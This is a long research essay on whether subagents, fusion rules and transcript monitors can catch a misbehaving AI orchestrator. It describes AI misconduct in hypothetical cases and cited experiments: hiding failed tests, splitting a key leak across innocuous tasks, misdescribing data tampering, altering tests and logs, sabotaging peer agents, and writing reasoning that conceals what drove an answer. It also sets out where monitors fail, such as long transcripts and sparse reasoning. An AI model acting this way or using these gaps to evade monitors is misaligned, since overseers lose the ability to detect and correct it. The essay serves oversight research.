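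Operators could instead set weights by role, giving more to whichever subagent has a grounded view of the claim. They could also ask each subagent for its evidence. A message that three of 412 tests failed is easier to check against the final report than a bare alarm. Sensor researchers similarly distinguish "hard" reports, which contain only a decision, from "soft" ones, which also include the strength of the evidence. According to *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks*, soft reports give better detection but require more communication.

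### Sending facts instead of verdicts

In the simplified Case B, keys leak if the orchestrator names the same file in two tasks. Neither subagent's instruction is evidence of a leak on its own, so no weighting of their alarms can help. But if each subagent used one bit to report which file the orchestrator had named, the fusion centre could compare the reports and detect every leak with no false alarms.

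Tsitsiklis points out that the messages most useful to the fusion centre can be very poor as local decisions, so a sensor's best message isn't necessarily its own tentative decision. In upward monitoring, asking every subagent "does this run look harmful?" may therefore discard the information that matters.

The theory's standard results do not cover this example. Viswanathan and Varshney show that when observations are independent given the true state, the best fusion rule never cancels an alarm because one more sensor reports. But in Case B the two instructions match in every harmful run and differ in every harmless one, so they are strongly dependent. If each subagent reported whenever it saw the credentials file, zero or two reports would indicate a leak, and one would indicate safety.

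The version of Case B in which harm requires three ingredients, each independently present in half of all releases, needs another rule. If each of the three subagents reports whenever its own ingredient is present, acting on any report flags 86% of harmless runs, and requiring two reports still flags 43%. Requiring all three catches every harmful run with no false alarms. In Case A, requiring every subagent to report would catch almost nothing.

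An operator would therefore have to know in advance how the evidence was likely to be spread and which facts to ask for. In a real release, thousands of facts might matter in combination. Subagents could send more of them, but the fusion centre would then be reading much of what an all-transcripts monitor reads.

### When subagents make the same mistakes

The calculations that favour large groups all assume independent errors, an assumption Tsitsiklis calls "fairly restrictive" even for physical sensors. If the eight equal subagents always report together or stay silent together, they perform the same as one subagent, with 25% detection and 1% false alarms, whether the operator requires one report or eight.

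Subagents can make the same mistakes without communicating. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, votes that do not influence one another can still be correlated through common causes, such as shared evidence, shared concepts or conditions that affect everyone's judgement. Subagents that run on the same model have the same training and may start with the same project instructions. The orchestrator is also a common cause, because it writes all their task prompts.

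Dietrich and List argue in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that Condorcet's independence assumption fails in this way. The assumption requires the truth about the defendant to be the latest common cause of the jurors' votes, but in courtrooms that cause is often the evidence all the jurors have seen. If that evidence is misleading, it can mislead the whole jury, however large.

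Suppose the orchestrator gives every subagent the same cover story, and the story deceives all of them in 60% of harmful runs. In the other 40%, each subagent has a 62.5% chance of reporting, independently of the rest. Each still detects 25% of harmful runs overall, so testing them one at a time would not distinguish this case from the independent one. But acting when at least one subagent reports now detects only 40% of harmful runs, and adding more subagents cannot raise that figure.

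| Illustrative case, with eight subagents | Any report: detection / false alarms | Two reports: detection / false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 90% / 7.7% | 63% / 0.27% |
| One cover story deceives all eight in 60% of harmful runs | 40% / 7.7% | 40% / 0.27% |
| All eight report or stay silent together | 25% / 1% | 25% / 1% |
| Case A: one informed subagent, seven uninformed | 91% / 7.7% | 6% / 0.27% |

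Shared errors do not always hurt. If the subagents detected harmful runs independently but all raised their false alarms in the same harmless runs, acting on any report would give 90% detection at only 1% false alarms, better than the monitor. If they instead all detected the same harmful runs but raised false alarms independently, the same rule would give 25% detection at 7.7% false alarms. An operator therefore needs to measure the subagents' agreement separately in harmful and harmless runs.

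Correcting for the correlations is possible in principle. *Optimal Data Fusion of Correlated Local Decisions in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems* extends Chair and Varshney's rule to dependent reports, using a correlation coefficient for every pair of sensors, every group of three, and so on. Eight subagents would require 247 coefficients for harmful runs and another 247 for harmless ones. Harmful runs are rare, so operators probably won't have enough examples to estimate the first set. Designing what the sensors should send is harder still, and *Decentralized Detection with Many Sensors* (2025) describes dependence as "severely complicating" that task.

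Anthropic's experiments suggest that copies of one model behave alike. In an early version of a task to build a game, 30 agents on the same model started at once, and 18 of them each created a branch (a separate line of work on the code) named "mvp-game-loop". Two agents picked at random from the 30 would have chosen the same name at least 35% of the time. In another experiment, Anthropic asked a swarm of agents to each build something impressive. Over half chose either a ray tracer, which renders images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could talk to each other.

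This evidence is only indirect, because it concerns how agents choose a name rather than whether they overlook misconduct. The results also don't include a correlation that could be used in the arithmetic above. The agents were in nearly identical situations, and Anthropic expects more variation in practice, where agents have different contexts and may run on different models. Subagents fall somewhere in between, since they receive different tasks but usually share a model and always share an orchestrator. Running them on several models would reduce one source of shared error, but the orchestrator could still give them all the same convincing cover story.

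### What happens when agents pool their facts by talking

Instead of sending separate reports, subagents could discuss the run and reach a joint verdict. Viswanathan and Varshney describe sensor networks that work this way, with each sensor revising its decision after seeing the others' until they agree. Such communication can improve detection in theory. Anthropic tested how well language models do something similar, using a "hidden profile" task, a design from research on human groups.

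Anthropic had groups of four agents choose between two options in scenarios such as hiring someone, making an investment or buying a property. The evidence all four agents shared supported the worse option, but individual agents held private facts that should have tipped the decision towards the better one. To succeed, an agent had to recognise that its private information was important, and the others had to give it more weight than the apparent consensus. After a discussion, each agent voted. Anthropic ran 400 episodes per model and counted how often the better option won a majority. For comparison, it also gave a single agent all the facts and had it choose.

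Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the better option about 85% of the time. Groups of the other models did so in only 17–36% of episodes, although single agents with all the facts scored close to 100%. With 400 episodes per model, chance can't explain differences this large. If a majority means at least three of the four votes, agents voting by coin toss would have succeeded in 31% of episodes, so the weakest groups did considerably worse than random. Anthropic compares the result to human groups, whose members tend to settle on what everyone already knows and either withhold unshared facts or don't press them.

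In the experiment, as in the comparison here, the evidence is divided among several agents, but a single reader could have all of it. An agent with a decisive fact that the others lack is in much the same position as the testing subagent in Case A. The results suggest that if subagents discuss and vote, their verdict could miss evidence that one of them has, at least with models weaker than Mythos 5.

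However, this task differs from monitoring an orchestrator in important ways. None of the agents was misaligned, so nobody was trying to hide the decisive facts or discredit the agent that held them. Anthropic also designed the task so that the shared evidence favored the wrong option, which need not be true of an ordinary run. The agents knew what question they had to answer, whereas a subagent busy with its own task may not be considering whether the orchestrator is honest. Every episode had a better option to find, so the results contain no equivalent of a false-alarm rate.

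The single agent with all the facts corresponds to a monitor that reads every transcript. Its job was easier than a dedicated monitor's, because it chose between two options in a short scenario, while a monitor has to find the relevant lines in the record of a long run. Anthropic reports no result for a group whose members each send their facts to a separate reader without discussing them first, a setup that would be closer to a reporting channel. That reader might approach the single agent's score if every subagent sent the right facts.

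## How well a dedicated monitor reads a transcript, and how far the transcript can be believed

In Anthropic's hidden-profile experiment, a single agent that had all the facts of a short scenario almost always chose correctly. A dedicated monitor has a harder job, because the record it reads may be hundreds of thousands of tokens long, the important lines are unmarked, and the suspected agent wrote much of it. The calculations for Case A and Case B assumed a perfect reader and a truthful record, but neither assumption is safe. Most of the evidence on how far real monitors fall short comes from a related setting, where the monitor reads the record of one agent working alone.

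### From transcript to score

The operator of a monitor chooses what record it reads, what instructions accompany the record, what form the verdict takes, and which verdicts count as an alarm. *Classifier context rot*, a study from the Anthropic Fellows Program, used instructions similar to those Anthropic uses for automated monitoring of finished transcripts. The instructions list the kinds of harm to flag, such as sabotage, deception and the subversion of oversight, and describe legitimate activity that the monitor should not flag. The monitor then answers "true" or "false".

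A yes-or-no answer leaves the operator no threshold to adjust. Storf and colleagues compared several formats using Gemini 2.5 Pro as the monitor. One yes-or-no answer per run gave a partial AUROC of 0.269, where a random monitor scores 0.1. Averaging five such answers raised this to 0.495 at five times the cost, while a single score from 1 to 10 reached 0.905. The monitor could evidently tell mildly odd runs from very suspicious ones, but a yes-or-no answer can't express that difference. Pramod and colleagues obtained finer scores by averaging five scores from each of the general-purpose models they ran themselves. For models built to classify content as safe or unsafe, they used the probability the model assigned to the "unsafe" verdict.

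Choosing a good prompt improves a monitor considerably, but refining it further adds little. Storf and colleagues tried 15 prompts with each of three monitor models on 2,000 synthetic transcripts and kept the best combinations. Rewriting those prompts by hand or with automated tools brought a significant further gain in only one case. They call the problem "whack-a-mole" because an instruction that corrects one kind of mistake changes how suspicious the monitor rates everything, which creates mistakes elsewhere. With the open model Kimi K2.6, picking the best of the 15 prompts raised partial AUROC by 0.19, and neither more elaborate prompting nor additional training significantly improved on that.

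### What monitors catch from actions alone

Storf and colleagues tested their monitors on 7,500 runs in which agents used real tools in isolated computer environments. The agents were GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and their tasks ranged from debugging scripts to handling email and payments. In half the runs, the agent had secret instructions to do something harmful, such as leaking data or disabling a log. The researchers removed those instructions and the agent's reasoning from the transcript, so the monitor saw only the user's messages, the tool calls and the results.

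The monitors chosen on two sets of synthetic transcripts had partial AUROC scores of 0.853 and 0.866. Storf and colleagues scale this metric so that 0.866 means the monitor detected an average of 86.6% of harmful runs as the false-alarm rate went from 0 to 20%. Detection could be much worse at the lowest false-alarm rates. For example, a monitor that detected no harmful runs until the false-alarm rate reached 2.7%, and all of them from there on, would get the same score but be useless to an operator who could tolerate only 1%.

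The test was also easier than deployment in some respects. Storf and colleagues chose egregious side tasks, and they kept a harmful run only if a check of the environment confirmed that the agent had succeeded. This excluded about 49% of the runs with a secret task, because the researchers could not tell an agent that had tried and failed from one that had ignored the instructions. Performance also depended heavily on the kind of work. Before its prompt was tuned, Kimi K2.6 scored 0.977 on command-line jobs but 0.433 on jobs where the agent could edit the code that ran or evaluated it.

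Storf and colleagues read the monitors' explanations and found that successful detections often relied on a mismatch between what the agent told the user and what it did with its tools. This evidence is available in Case A when the testing subagent lists the failures in its reply. Monitors also picked up on needlessly complicated code and revealing comments in it. They tended to miss harmful actions that came with a plausible technical justification.

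Letting the monitor reason before it answers can help, but not with every model. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) compares two versions of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and the version that reasons first missed far fewer cases of misbehaviour. Two DeepSeek models, one of them built for reasoning, missed about as many cases as each other.

Adding the agent's own reasoning to the transcript can also help a monitor. When Storf and colleagues did this, their monitors caught more of the runs in which the agent spelled out its secret task in its reasoning but left no matching evidence in its tool calls. The researchers consider the reasoning useful when it can be trusted.

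### Long transcripts

Coding agents often produce transcripts of more than 500,000 tokens, but benchmarks for monitors have rarely included any longer than 100,000. To test the effect of length, *Classifier context rot* added 800,000 tokens of harmless coding work to the start of transcripts in which an agent maliciously disables a firewall. Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro missed the harmful actions 2 to 30 times as often as in the original transcripts.

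The researchers adjusted the prompt for each model to keep false alarms below 2% on clean transcripts. They did not measure the false-alarm rates precisely, so comparing one model's results on short and long transcripts is more reliable than comparing different models. All three models now have successors, which may perform better.

The position of the harmful action mattered as well as the length of the transcript, and monitors did worst when the action was in the middle. With 500,000 tokens of harmless work before it and 100,000 after, a monitor that did not reason before answering detected only 5% of cases. The detection rate of Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning also fell, but much less. Even when the harmful action was a single conspicuous command, none of the three models caught every instance in the long transcripts.

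These results weaken the case for an all-transcripts monitor that reads everything in one pass. If the orchestrator and its eight subagents each produced 100,000 tokens, the combined record would contain 900,000. By Blackwell's argument, that record is at least as informative as any subagent's view of the same events. In practice, a subagent that reads 100,000 tokens might notice a line that the monitor overlooks among 900,000. Subagents could therefore have an advantage even when every relevant fact is on record. But the operator can remove much of this advantage by giving each subagent's transcript to a separate monitor, which would have an equally short text to read.

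The study tried several remedies. Running the monitor repeatedly during a session helped, because each check caught harmful actions while they were still near the end of the record. Reminders after every tool call to look for harmful actions improved detection of the conspicuous commands, but not of the subtler firewall cases with 300,000 tokens of padding on each side. Training GPT-4.1 on artificial examples helped it detect very similar ones, but did not significantly improve its results on the subtler cases.

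A monitor reads much more if it rereads the transcript at each check. As Pramod and colleagues note, a monitor that looks at each message once reads no more than the length of the transcript. If a transcript has 200 messages of equal length, a monitor that starts again from the beginning after every message would read about 100 times the transcript's length, and one that does so after every tenth message would read 10.5 times its length.

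Another approach divides the record into segments. A layered monitor summarises each segment and judges the run from the summaries, while a sequential monitor reads the segments in order and carries its findings forward. Summarising segments independently can hide a plan spread across several harmless-looking steps, but reading the whole record in a single pass can miss a crucial detail. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Stress Testing Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Against Covert Misalignment*, combined a judgement of the whole record with weights for its most important segments, much as Chair and Varshney's rule adds up weighted reports. In tests where agents tried to conceal a side task, their monitor reached an AUROC of 0.91 and detected 74% of harmful runs at a 5% false-alarm rate.

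Deciding in advance what a monitor should keep track of may matter more than how much text it sees. *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) cites an experiment by Hills, Caspary and Cooper Stickland on attacks spread over a series of code changes. A monitor that tracked suspicious links between the changes detected these attacks substantially better than monitors that just saw more of the history. Combining it with other monitors reduced the share of gradual attacks that went undetected from 93% to 47%. This result is relevant to Case B because the evidence there is also spread out. The long-transcript study tested only harmful actions confined to a short section.

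### Evidence a monitor has but does not use

A monitor may miss a harmful run because the record contains no evidence of it, or because the monitor fails to use the evidence that is there. Xu's study separates these two causes by calculating the best score any reader could achieve and comparing it with real monitors' scores.

The setting is a service that stores personal details for many customers. A customer asks for one of their own details, such as a delivery address, and the assistant replies with either the right one or one that belongs to somebody else. The monitor reads the exchange and approves or blocks it. Xu measures performance by balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of harmless exchanges that the monitor approves. No monitor that sees only one exchange can do better than this:

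highest balanced accuracy = ½ + ½ × TV

Total variation distance (TV) measures how much the records of harmful and harmless runs differ. It equals the largest gap between detection rate and false-alarm rate that any reader could achieve. The best possible score is 50%, the same as guessing, when TV is 0, and rises to 100% when TV is 1.

The formula applies to the orchestrator's transcript in Case A. If the subagent's reply omits the failures and the orchestrator always claims a pass, TV is 0 and no monitor can exceed 50% balanced accuracy. If the reply lists the failures, TV is 1. If the reply omits them and the orchestrator claims a pass in only half its reports, the best monitor flags every claimed pass, which flags all the lies and 47% of the harmless runs. TV is then 0.53, and balanced accuracy can reach at most 76%.

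Xu tested nine models on exchanges with a total variation distance (TV) of 0 and on others with a higher TV. At a TV of 0, all nine did about as well as guessing, which was the best possible result. At a TV of 1, the leaked detail was always of the wrong kind, such as a blood type in place of an address. A 20-line program that checked for this scored 100%, so the exchanges contained all the evidence needed, but the models mostly failed to use it and averaged 60.9%.

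More capable models were not detectably better, but a comparison of only nine models could reveal only a large effect. The nine models ranged from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, so the strongest monitors now available might do better. Telling the models to check whether the value was the right kind for the field raised their average from 58.9% to 83.8%. The same instruction made no difference when TV was 0, as the formula predicts.

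Many leaks can't be recognised from one exchange, because another customer's address looks like any other address. Xu therefore tested the monitor with something to compare the reply with.

| What the monitor had in addition to the exchange | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Instructions to imagine a second run and compare the two | 50.4% |
| The correct stored value, without a rule for comparing it | 68.2% |
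| A second run that had really taken place, and a comparison rule | 90.0% |
| The correct stored value and a comparison rule | 100% |

The imagined second runs were useless because they matched the true result only 1.2% of the time. A monitor needed both a reliable reference and an instruction to compare the record with it.

A second run is a form of active inspection because it produces evidence that the original record lacks, but it still depends on knowing where to look. When the monitor compared only the detail the customer had asked for, it caught 99.7% of leaks there but 1.4% of leaks elsewhere in the reply. When it compared the whole reply, it caught 90.4% of the leaks elsewhere, but it also flagged 75.7% of clean traffic, because the assistant rarely words an answer the same way twice. An operator who reruns the 412 tests in Case A would face a similar limit, since the rerun could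 expose a false claim about the tests without showing where crash reports go.

Xu also found that models can be poor judges of a test for monitors. Two frontier models approved all 40 scenarios in an early version of the benchmark. A simple statistical test then revealed a bias, with the leaked value larger or later than the correct one in 25 of 28 comparable pairs. Correcting this bias overturned three of the study's own findings. When a language model has labelled the runs in a monitoring benchmark, the reported detection rate may therefore be wrong even if a second model approved the labels.

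### How far the written reasoning can be believed

An orchestrator is most likely to state its aims in its chain of thought. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra, the company's most capable widely released model, reported that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is less likely to write incriminating information in its reasoning and better able to control what that reasoning looks like.

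OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as the monitor, answered a question about what Astra had done in a task. Depending on the test, the monitor had to judge whether a hint had influenced Astra's answer, which steps Astra had taken to solve a problem, or whether its code had cheated on a test. The monitor saw only the reasoning, only the actions and outputs, or everything. OpenAI scored it with g-mean², which multiplies the detection rate by the share of negative cases the monitor leaves unflagged.

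As in OpenAI's 2025 study of monitorability, monitors that saw the reasoning did substantially better than those that saw only actions, and longer reasoning generally made detection easier. But at most reasoning lengths, Astra scored lower than Sol, both when the monitor saw only the reasoning and when it saw everything. Only the monitor that saw actions alone did better on Astra than on Sol.

Most of the decline came from Astra writing less. Its reasoning was shorter and more often empty or nearly empty, and it often left out evidence the monitor needed. In several tests, the gap between the models largely closed when OpenAI compared longer stretches of reasoning of equal length. A better monitor wouldn't solve this part of the problem, because it couldn't recover from the reasoning what Astra didn't write.

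In other tests Astra wrote enough reasoning, but it was a poor guide to what had influenced the model. When OpenAI inserted a patient's opinion into a set of health questions, Astra's answers shifted, but its written reasoning justified them on grounds that appeared independent of that opinion. On coding tasks that could not be solved honestly, Astra often described its workaround as ordinary reorganisation of the code, while Sol stated more plainly that it was bypassing a constraint. OpenAI does not regard Astra's wording as necessarily deliberate, but a monitor that took it at face value would still be misled.

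The better results from actions alone are only partly reassuring. Some of the gain was real, because Astra more often acknowledged in its final answers the hints it had used. In other tests, the difference came from the monitor misjudging Sol's transcripts, or from Astra's attempts at concealment being clumsier than Sol's.

OpenAI also tested how well Astra could follow instructions about how to write its reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding particular words. In reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the earlier GPT-5.5 Thinking. This shows that Astra has some ability to control its reasoning, but is no evidence that it uses that ability to hide anything in ordinary work. When OpenAI instructed Astra to hide sabotage, monitors with access to its actions performed significantly better than those that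 saw only its reasoning.

People who have studied the results disagree about how serious they are. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the system card, quotes the OpenAI researcher Tomek Korbak, who attributes the decline to a jump in intelligence and says that monitors with access to both reasoning and actions "still work reliably". The commentary argues that the drop is too large for greater capability alone to explain. Recurrent depth, an architecture that lets a model do more of its thinking without writing it down, may have contributed, but OpenAI believes that Astra uses too little of it for it to have much effect.

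Safety researchers interviewed for Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) were more concerned about the precedent. They feared that other companies would take the technique further, until humans could no longer read a model's reasoning. Independent evidence about Astra is limited. According to the commentary, the UK AI Security Institute did not finish testing how well monitors detect misconduct when Astra works as an agent.

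Lower monitorability also makes a monitor's results harder to interpret, because the number of flags depends on both how often a model misbehaves and how often the monitor detects it. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. OpenAI presents this as evidence of better alignment, and its other evaluations support this. But the number of correct flags would also have halved if Astra had misbehaved as often as Sol and the monitor had detected half as much of it. The commentary raises a similar objection to the parts of OpenAI's case for Astra's alignment that rely on reading the model's reasoning.

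OpenAI found no evidence that Astra can conceal the reasoning it needs for a hard task inside unrelated text, so a complicated plan may still leave traces. But the commentary points out that reasoning can be useful to a plan without revealing its purpose. An orchestrator in Case B could write accurately and at length about settings files and server addresses without mentioning its reason for arranging them that way. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading the chain of thought.

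### What the orchestrator writes and what others record

The orchestrator writes its own reasoning, plans, summaries and final report. The software that runs it can separately record each tool call, its result, and the time of both. A transcript contains both kinds of entry, but they deserve different amounts of trust, because a summary is evidence of what the orchestrator chose to write and a recorded result of what a tool returned.

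Storf and colleagues illustrate this difference with a synthetic example. A user asks an agent to compare two models on several tests, including a safety test. The agent finds 58 duplicate entries in the safety test and keeps the version of each that is marked as easier, which makes the models look safer than they are. It then tells the user that it has improved the quality of the data. A monitor that relied on this description would see careful data cleaning, but the recorded code shows the rule for choosing which questions to keep.

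In Case A, the records differ in who produces them and in what they can prove.

| Record | Who produces it | What it is evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and plans | The orchestrator | What it wrote down, which may omit or misstate its reasons |
| Final report | The orchestrator | What it told the company, whether true or false |
| Task prompts | The orchestrator writes them and the software logs them | What it asked each subagent to do |
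| Reply about the tests | The testing subagent | What that subagent told the orchestrator |
| Test output | The testing software | Which tests failed, if no agent has altered the tests or the output |

An accurate log can still be misleading. If an agent changes a test so that it always passes, the log will correctly record a pass. Partly for this reason, Storf and colleagues checked the environment itself, rather than relying on transcripts, to decide which of their runs were harmful. If the secret task was to sabotage a monitoring function, for example, they executed the function at the end of the run to see whether it still worked. Operators could run similar checks on the few claims that matter most.

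The orchestrator must also be unable to change the log. A transcript stored as an ordinary file offers little protection if an agent has permission to edit it, and the altered transcripts in the July 2026 Hugging Face incident show that this risk is real. The operator can have the surrounding software send each entry, as it occurs, to a separate store that the agents have no permission to change. This protects the record of what passed through the software, but the orchestrator's own statements in that record may still be false, and any action the software never handled will be missing.

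A subagent's reply can also mislead a monitor. The software can prove the form in which the reply arrived, but the orchestrator may have asked a narrow question to get it. A monitor that sees the task prompt alongside the reply can tell what the orchestrator did not ask about.

### What a real monitor could do in the two cases

If the testing subagent lists the failures in its reply in Case A, a monitor has a good chance of noticing that the final report doesn't match it, unless the transcript is very long. Xu's results suggest that the operator should give the monitor a specific instruction, such as to compare each claim in the final report with the tool results that support it, instead of asking only whether the run looks suspicious.

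If the reply omits the failures, the orchestrator's reasoning could reveal only that it chose not to ask for them, even if that reasoning is perfectly candid. To make the same comparison as before, the monitor needs the testing subagent's transcript, a separate log from the testing software, or permission to rerun the tests.

In Case B, the monitor depends less on the orchestrator's honesty. The orchestrator can write a misleading plan or final report, but the subagents follow its task prompts, so it can't misstate in a prompt which file should hold the keys without changing where the keys go. A log of the prompts therefore gives the monitor a reliable account of most of the scheme, even if the orchestrator's reasoning is empty.

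The prompts are hard to connect. The relevant details are a file name in two of them and a server address in a third, and a layered monitor could easily drop one when it summarises each task. Telling it to trace where customers' keys are stored and what leaves the company's systems would direct it to the right details. Because each task is ordinary software work, a general instruction to look for harm might not be enough.

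Like a subagent, a monitor would need to know who owns the new address to tell Case B from its harmless twin. The operator could supply a list of the company's servers and an instruction to check every changed address against it. In Xu's much simpler test, a reference of this kind raised balanced accuracy to 68.2% without a comparison rule and to 100% with one. The subagent that updates the addresses could make the same check if it had the list.

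## Whether subagents notice misconduct above them and report it

In Case B, a subagent with a list of the company's servers could discover that crash reports will go to an outsider. The company benefits only if the subagent recognises this as a problem and tells someone other than the orchestrator. The fusion rules use a single number for a subagent's detection rate, but the subagent can fail at any of these steps.

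### From evidence to a report

In the earlier database example, the orchestrator tells a subagent that real customers' names are invented test data. Before the operator gets a useful report, the subagent must notice the contradiction, judge that the operator would want to know about it, and send a report through a channel the orchestrator doesn't control. The chance of a useful report is the product of three probabilities:

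P(useful report) = P(notices) × P(judges correctly, if it notices) × P(reports, if it judges correctly)

If a subagent notices 90% of such contradictions, judges 80% of those correctly and reports 10% of those it judges correctly, the operator learns of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 7.2% of them. The rates can be multiplied even if the steps are not independent, because the second and third rates apply only to cases that passed the previous step.

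With these numbers, even if subagents noticed and correctly judged every case, the chance of a report would rise only to 10%. If noticing and judgement stayed the same but subagents reported half of the cases they judged correctly instead of a tenth, the chance would rise to 36%. Adding subagents helps if several of them have the evidence. Eight that decide independently would produce at least one report 45% of the time. In Case A, however, only one subagent has seen the failed tests, so the chance stays at 7%.

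False alarms arise through the same steps. Suppose the subagent sees something odd in 30% of harmless runs, wrongly judges a fifth of these to be misconduct, and reports a tenth of those, for a false-alarm rate of 0.6%. If it instead reported half of everything it judged to be misconduct, false alarms would rise to 3% and detection to 36%. In both cases, a report would be 12 times as likely in a harmful run as in a harmless one, so under Chair and Varshney's rule the report's weight would stay at log₂ 12, or about 3.6 bits.

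If a subagent is equally reluctant to report when it is right and when it is wrong, its reluctance makes its reports rarer but not more credible. Its reports become more credible if its judgement improves.

No published experiment appears to have measured all three steps for subagents watching an orchestrator. The evidence comes from related settings and usually covers one or two of the steps.

### Noticing a false statement

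Anthropic's scouts experiment tested whether a model notices that one of its sources is lying. In each episode, the model, called the listener, made ten to fifteen scored decisions based on reports from four scouts, one of them a liar. Nobody warned the listener that a source might be unreliable.

Anthropic compared the listeners with a simple policy of trusting every report and an ideal policy of identifying the liar. In the route decisions, a listener following the ideal policy would ignore a scout as soon as that scout's reports contradicted those of two others. Newer models came closer to the ideal policy across all the scenarios.

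The accuracies mentioned earlier, 0.62 at worst for the Sonnet models and about 0.85 for Mythos 5, measure how often the listener decided well, not how often it detected the liar. A listener could choose the right route without identifying the liar, or identify the liar and still lack the information to choose well.

A subagent typically receives one task prompt, so it has fewer chances to catch a lie than a listener that hears from the same scouts ten or more times. But it can compare the prompt with files it has opened itself, which are better evidence than another scout's word.

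The orchestrator also has authority that the scouts lacked, because it gives the subagent its instructions, whereas the scouts were the listeners' peers. Anthropic suggests that models defend poorly against deceptive sources partly because most applications test them on following instructions, where their only aim is to fulfil a user's request. A subagent works in the same kind of setting, so it may be less sceptical of its orchestrator than the listeners were of the scouts.

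Agents can be much more critical when checking is part of their job. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course et al., 2026) describes a 120-billion-parameter model that the company General Reasoning trained to work in organisations. A CEO agent, equivalent to an orchestrator, hires up to eight specialists. All of them run on the same model, and training rewards every agent for the organisation's total result. During training, the share of runs in which agents reviewed each other's work rose from 40% to 67%.

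Some of these reviews caught false claims like those in Case A. In a task to design an optical component, a verifier recalculated all 30 test cases from the data files and found that a colleague's reported design failed every optical constraint. The colleague repeated the calculation and found a bug in its own script. In a betting task, an analyst hired to criticise a prediction model showed that the model would have lost money, and the CEO ordered the trading to stop. Reviewers also raised false alarms. One wrongly corrected a colleague's accurate reading of a chemical structure.

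Zarov and colleagues give these as examples and do not measure how many errors the reviewers missed. The errors were unintentional, and the reviewers were mostly checking their peers. But each specialist could read the complete record of any other agent, including the CEO, which subagents in Claude Code ordinarily cannot do. With that access, the testing subagent in Case A could have looked for a draft of the final report and compared it with the test results.

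In the software tasks that Shen and colleagues set for organisations of agents, reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve a colleague's work without checking whether it conflicted with their own. The researchers argue that such a reviewer provides only the appearance of oversight. Having one may even make matters worse, because each agent can assume that ethical problems are somebody else's responsibility and examine its own work less closely.

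### Judging what has gone wrong

A contradiction may have an innocent explanation. In the database example, the orchestrator could have repeated an outdated description, or someone could have loaded real data by mistake. The subagent has to decide how seriously to take the discrepancy without seeing the orchestrator's reasoning.

In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents badly misjudged a conflict. Three copies of the same model shared a server, and each had instructions to rewrite a program there in a different programming language. None knew about the others at first. Their instructions were incompatible, but none had set out to obstruct the others.

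Every model Anthropic tested nevertheless soon assumed that the other agents were deliberately impeding its work and began to sabotage them. Agents disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly killed competing processes, and planted malicious code that appeared to belong to another agent. They had noticed a real problem but misunderstood its cause. A subagent that made the same mistake about an honest orchestrator would send a false alarm or respond in a more harmful way.

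Some models later corrected the error. The agents reached a truce in 98% of 120 runs with Mythos 5, whereas most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never reached a settlement. In many of the runs that ended well, the agents explained the conflict to each other, removed their malicious code and asked a human to intervene. This is encouraging for upward monitoring, but the Mythos models often locked other agents out before resolving the conflict productively.

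Shen and colleagues observed the opposite error, in which agents recognised an ethical problem and treated it as something to manage. When one agent in the consultancy proposed an unethical strategy, others added warnings to it instead of rejecting it. One proposal included a "Defensible Practice Score" that tracked whether the compliance paperwork was complete. Single agents given the same task switched entirely to ethical alternatives. The researchers drew these findings from reading transcripts and do not report how often the pattern occurred.

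Making subagents generally more suspicious would raise both detection and false alarms. Anthropic describes a similar tradeoff between the scouts and its hidden-profile task, in which groups gave too little weight to an agent with decisive private facts. More scepticism helps against a lying scout but makes it harder for a lone agent with the right answer to persuade the others.

Operators could instead ask the subagent only whether any statement in its task prompt contradicted what it found, and leave someone with more context to decide whether the contradiction amounts to misconduct. In the database example, the subagent would report only that the prompt described the data as invented and that the tables contain real names.

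### Three tests of whether agents report

Zarov and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on the last step, reporting. They tested ten checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved between training steps 50 and 200, in three scenarios where agents encountered wrongdoing and could report it to humans. They ran each scenario 30 times per checkpoint. The scenarios draw on the July 2026 Hugging Face incident, in which none of the agents alerted a human.

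In the takeover scenario, eight agents had the power to override a human committee and take control from it. They could petition the committee or report a concern to an independent inspector-general. In the cyberattack scenario, agents playing accomplices pressed the others to join an attack on a simulated model-hosting service, so that they could claim credit for an evaluation task they could not solve. The agents under test could alert the team running the evaluations. In the whistleblowing scenario, engineers had to decide whether to sign a doctored safety report about a product that could catch fire, and they could also inform a regulator.

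| Scenario | Harmful action | Reports at step 50 | Lowest level | Reports at step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | No agent took control | Every run | At most 7% of runs, from step 100 onwards | At most 7% of runs |
| Cyberattack | No agent joined the attack | 77% of runs | 0% of runs, from step 186 onwards | 0% of runs |
| Whistleblowing | At least 99% of engineers refused to sign | 68% of engineers | 36–38% of engineers, at steps 165–170 | 53% of engineers |

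The agents kept refusing to do harm but largely stopped reporting it. Reports of the cyberattack fell to 20% of runs by step 100 and to 0–3% from step 150 onward. The agents also had a formal tool for stopping the exercise but used it in only one of the 300 runs.

The agents stopped reporting well before many of them stopped considering it, so a failure to notice the problem does not explain the fall in reporting. Through step 180, at least one agent considered alerting the evaluations team in its reasoning in 97% to 100% of cyberattack runs. That share fell to 90% at steps 186–190 and to 70% at step 200.

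Thirty runs give only a rough estimate of a low rate, so the true rate could be almost 10% even if no run contains a report. But chance can't explain a fall from 77% to zero, and the same pattern persisted over several checkpoints. For the last three checkpoints, from step 186 onwards, the accomplices ran on the model under test instead of the step-150 model, so the pressure on the honest agents was not identical to that in earlier tests. Reports had already become very rare before this change.

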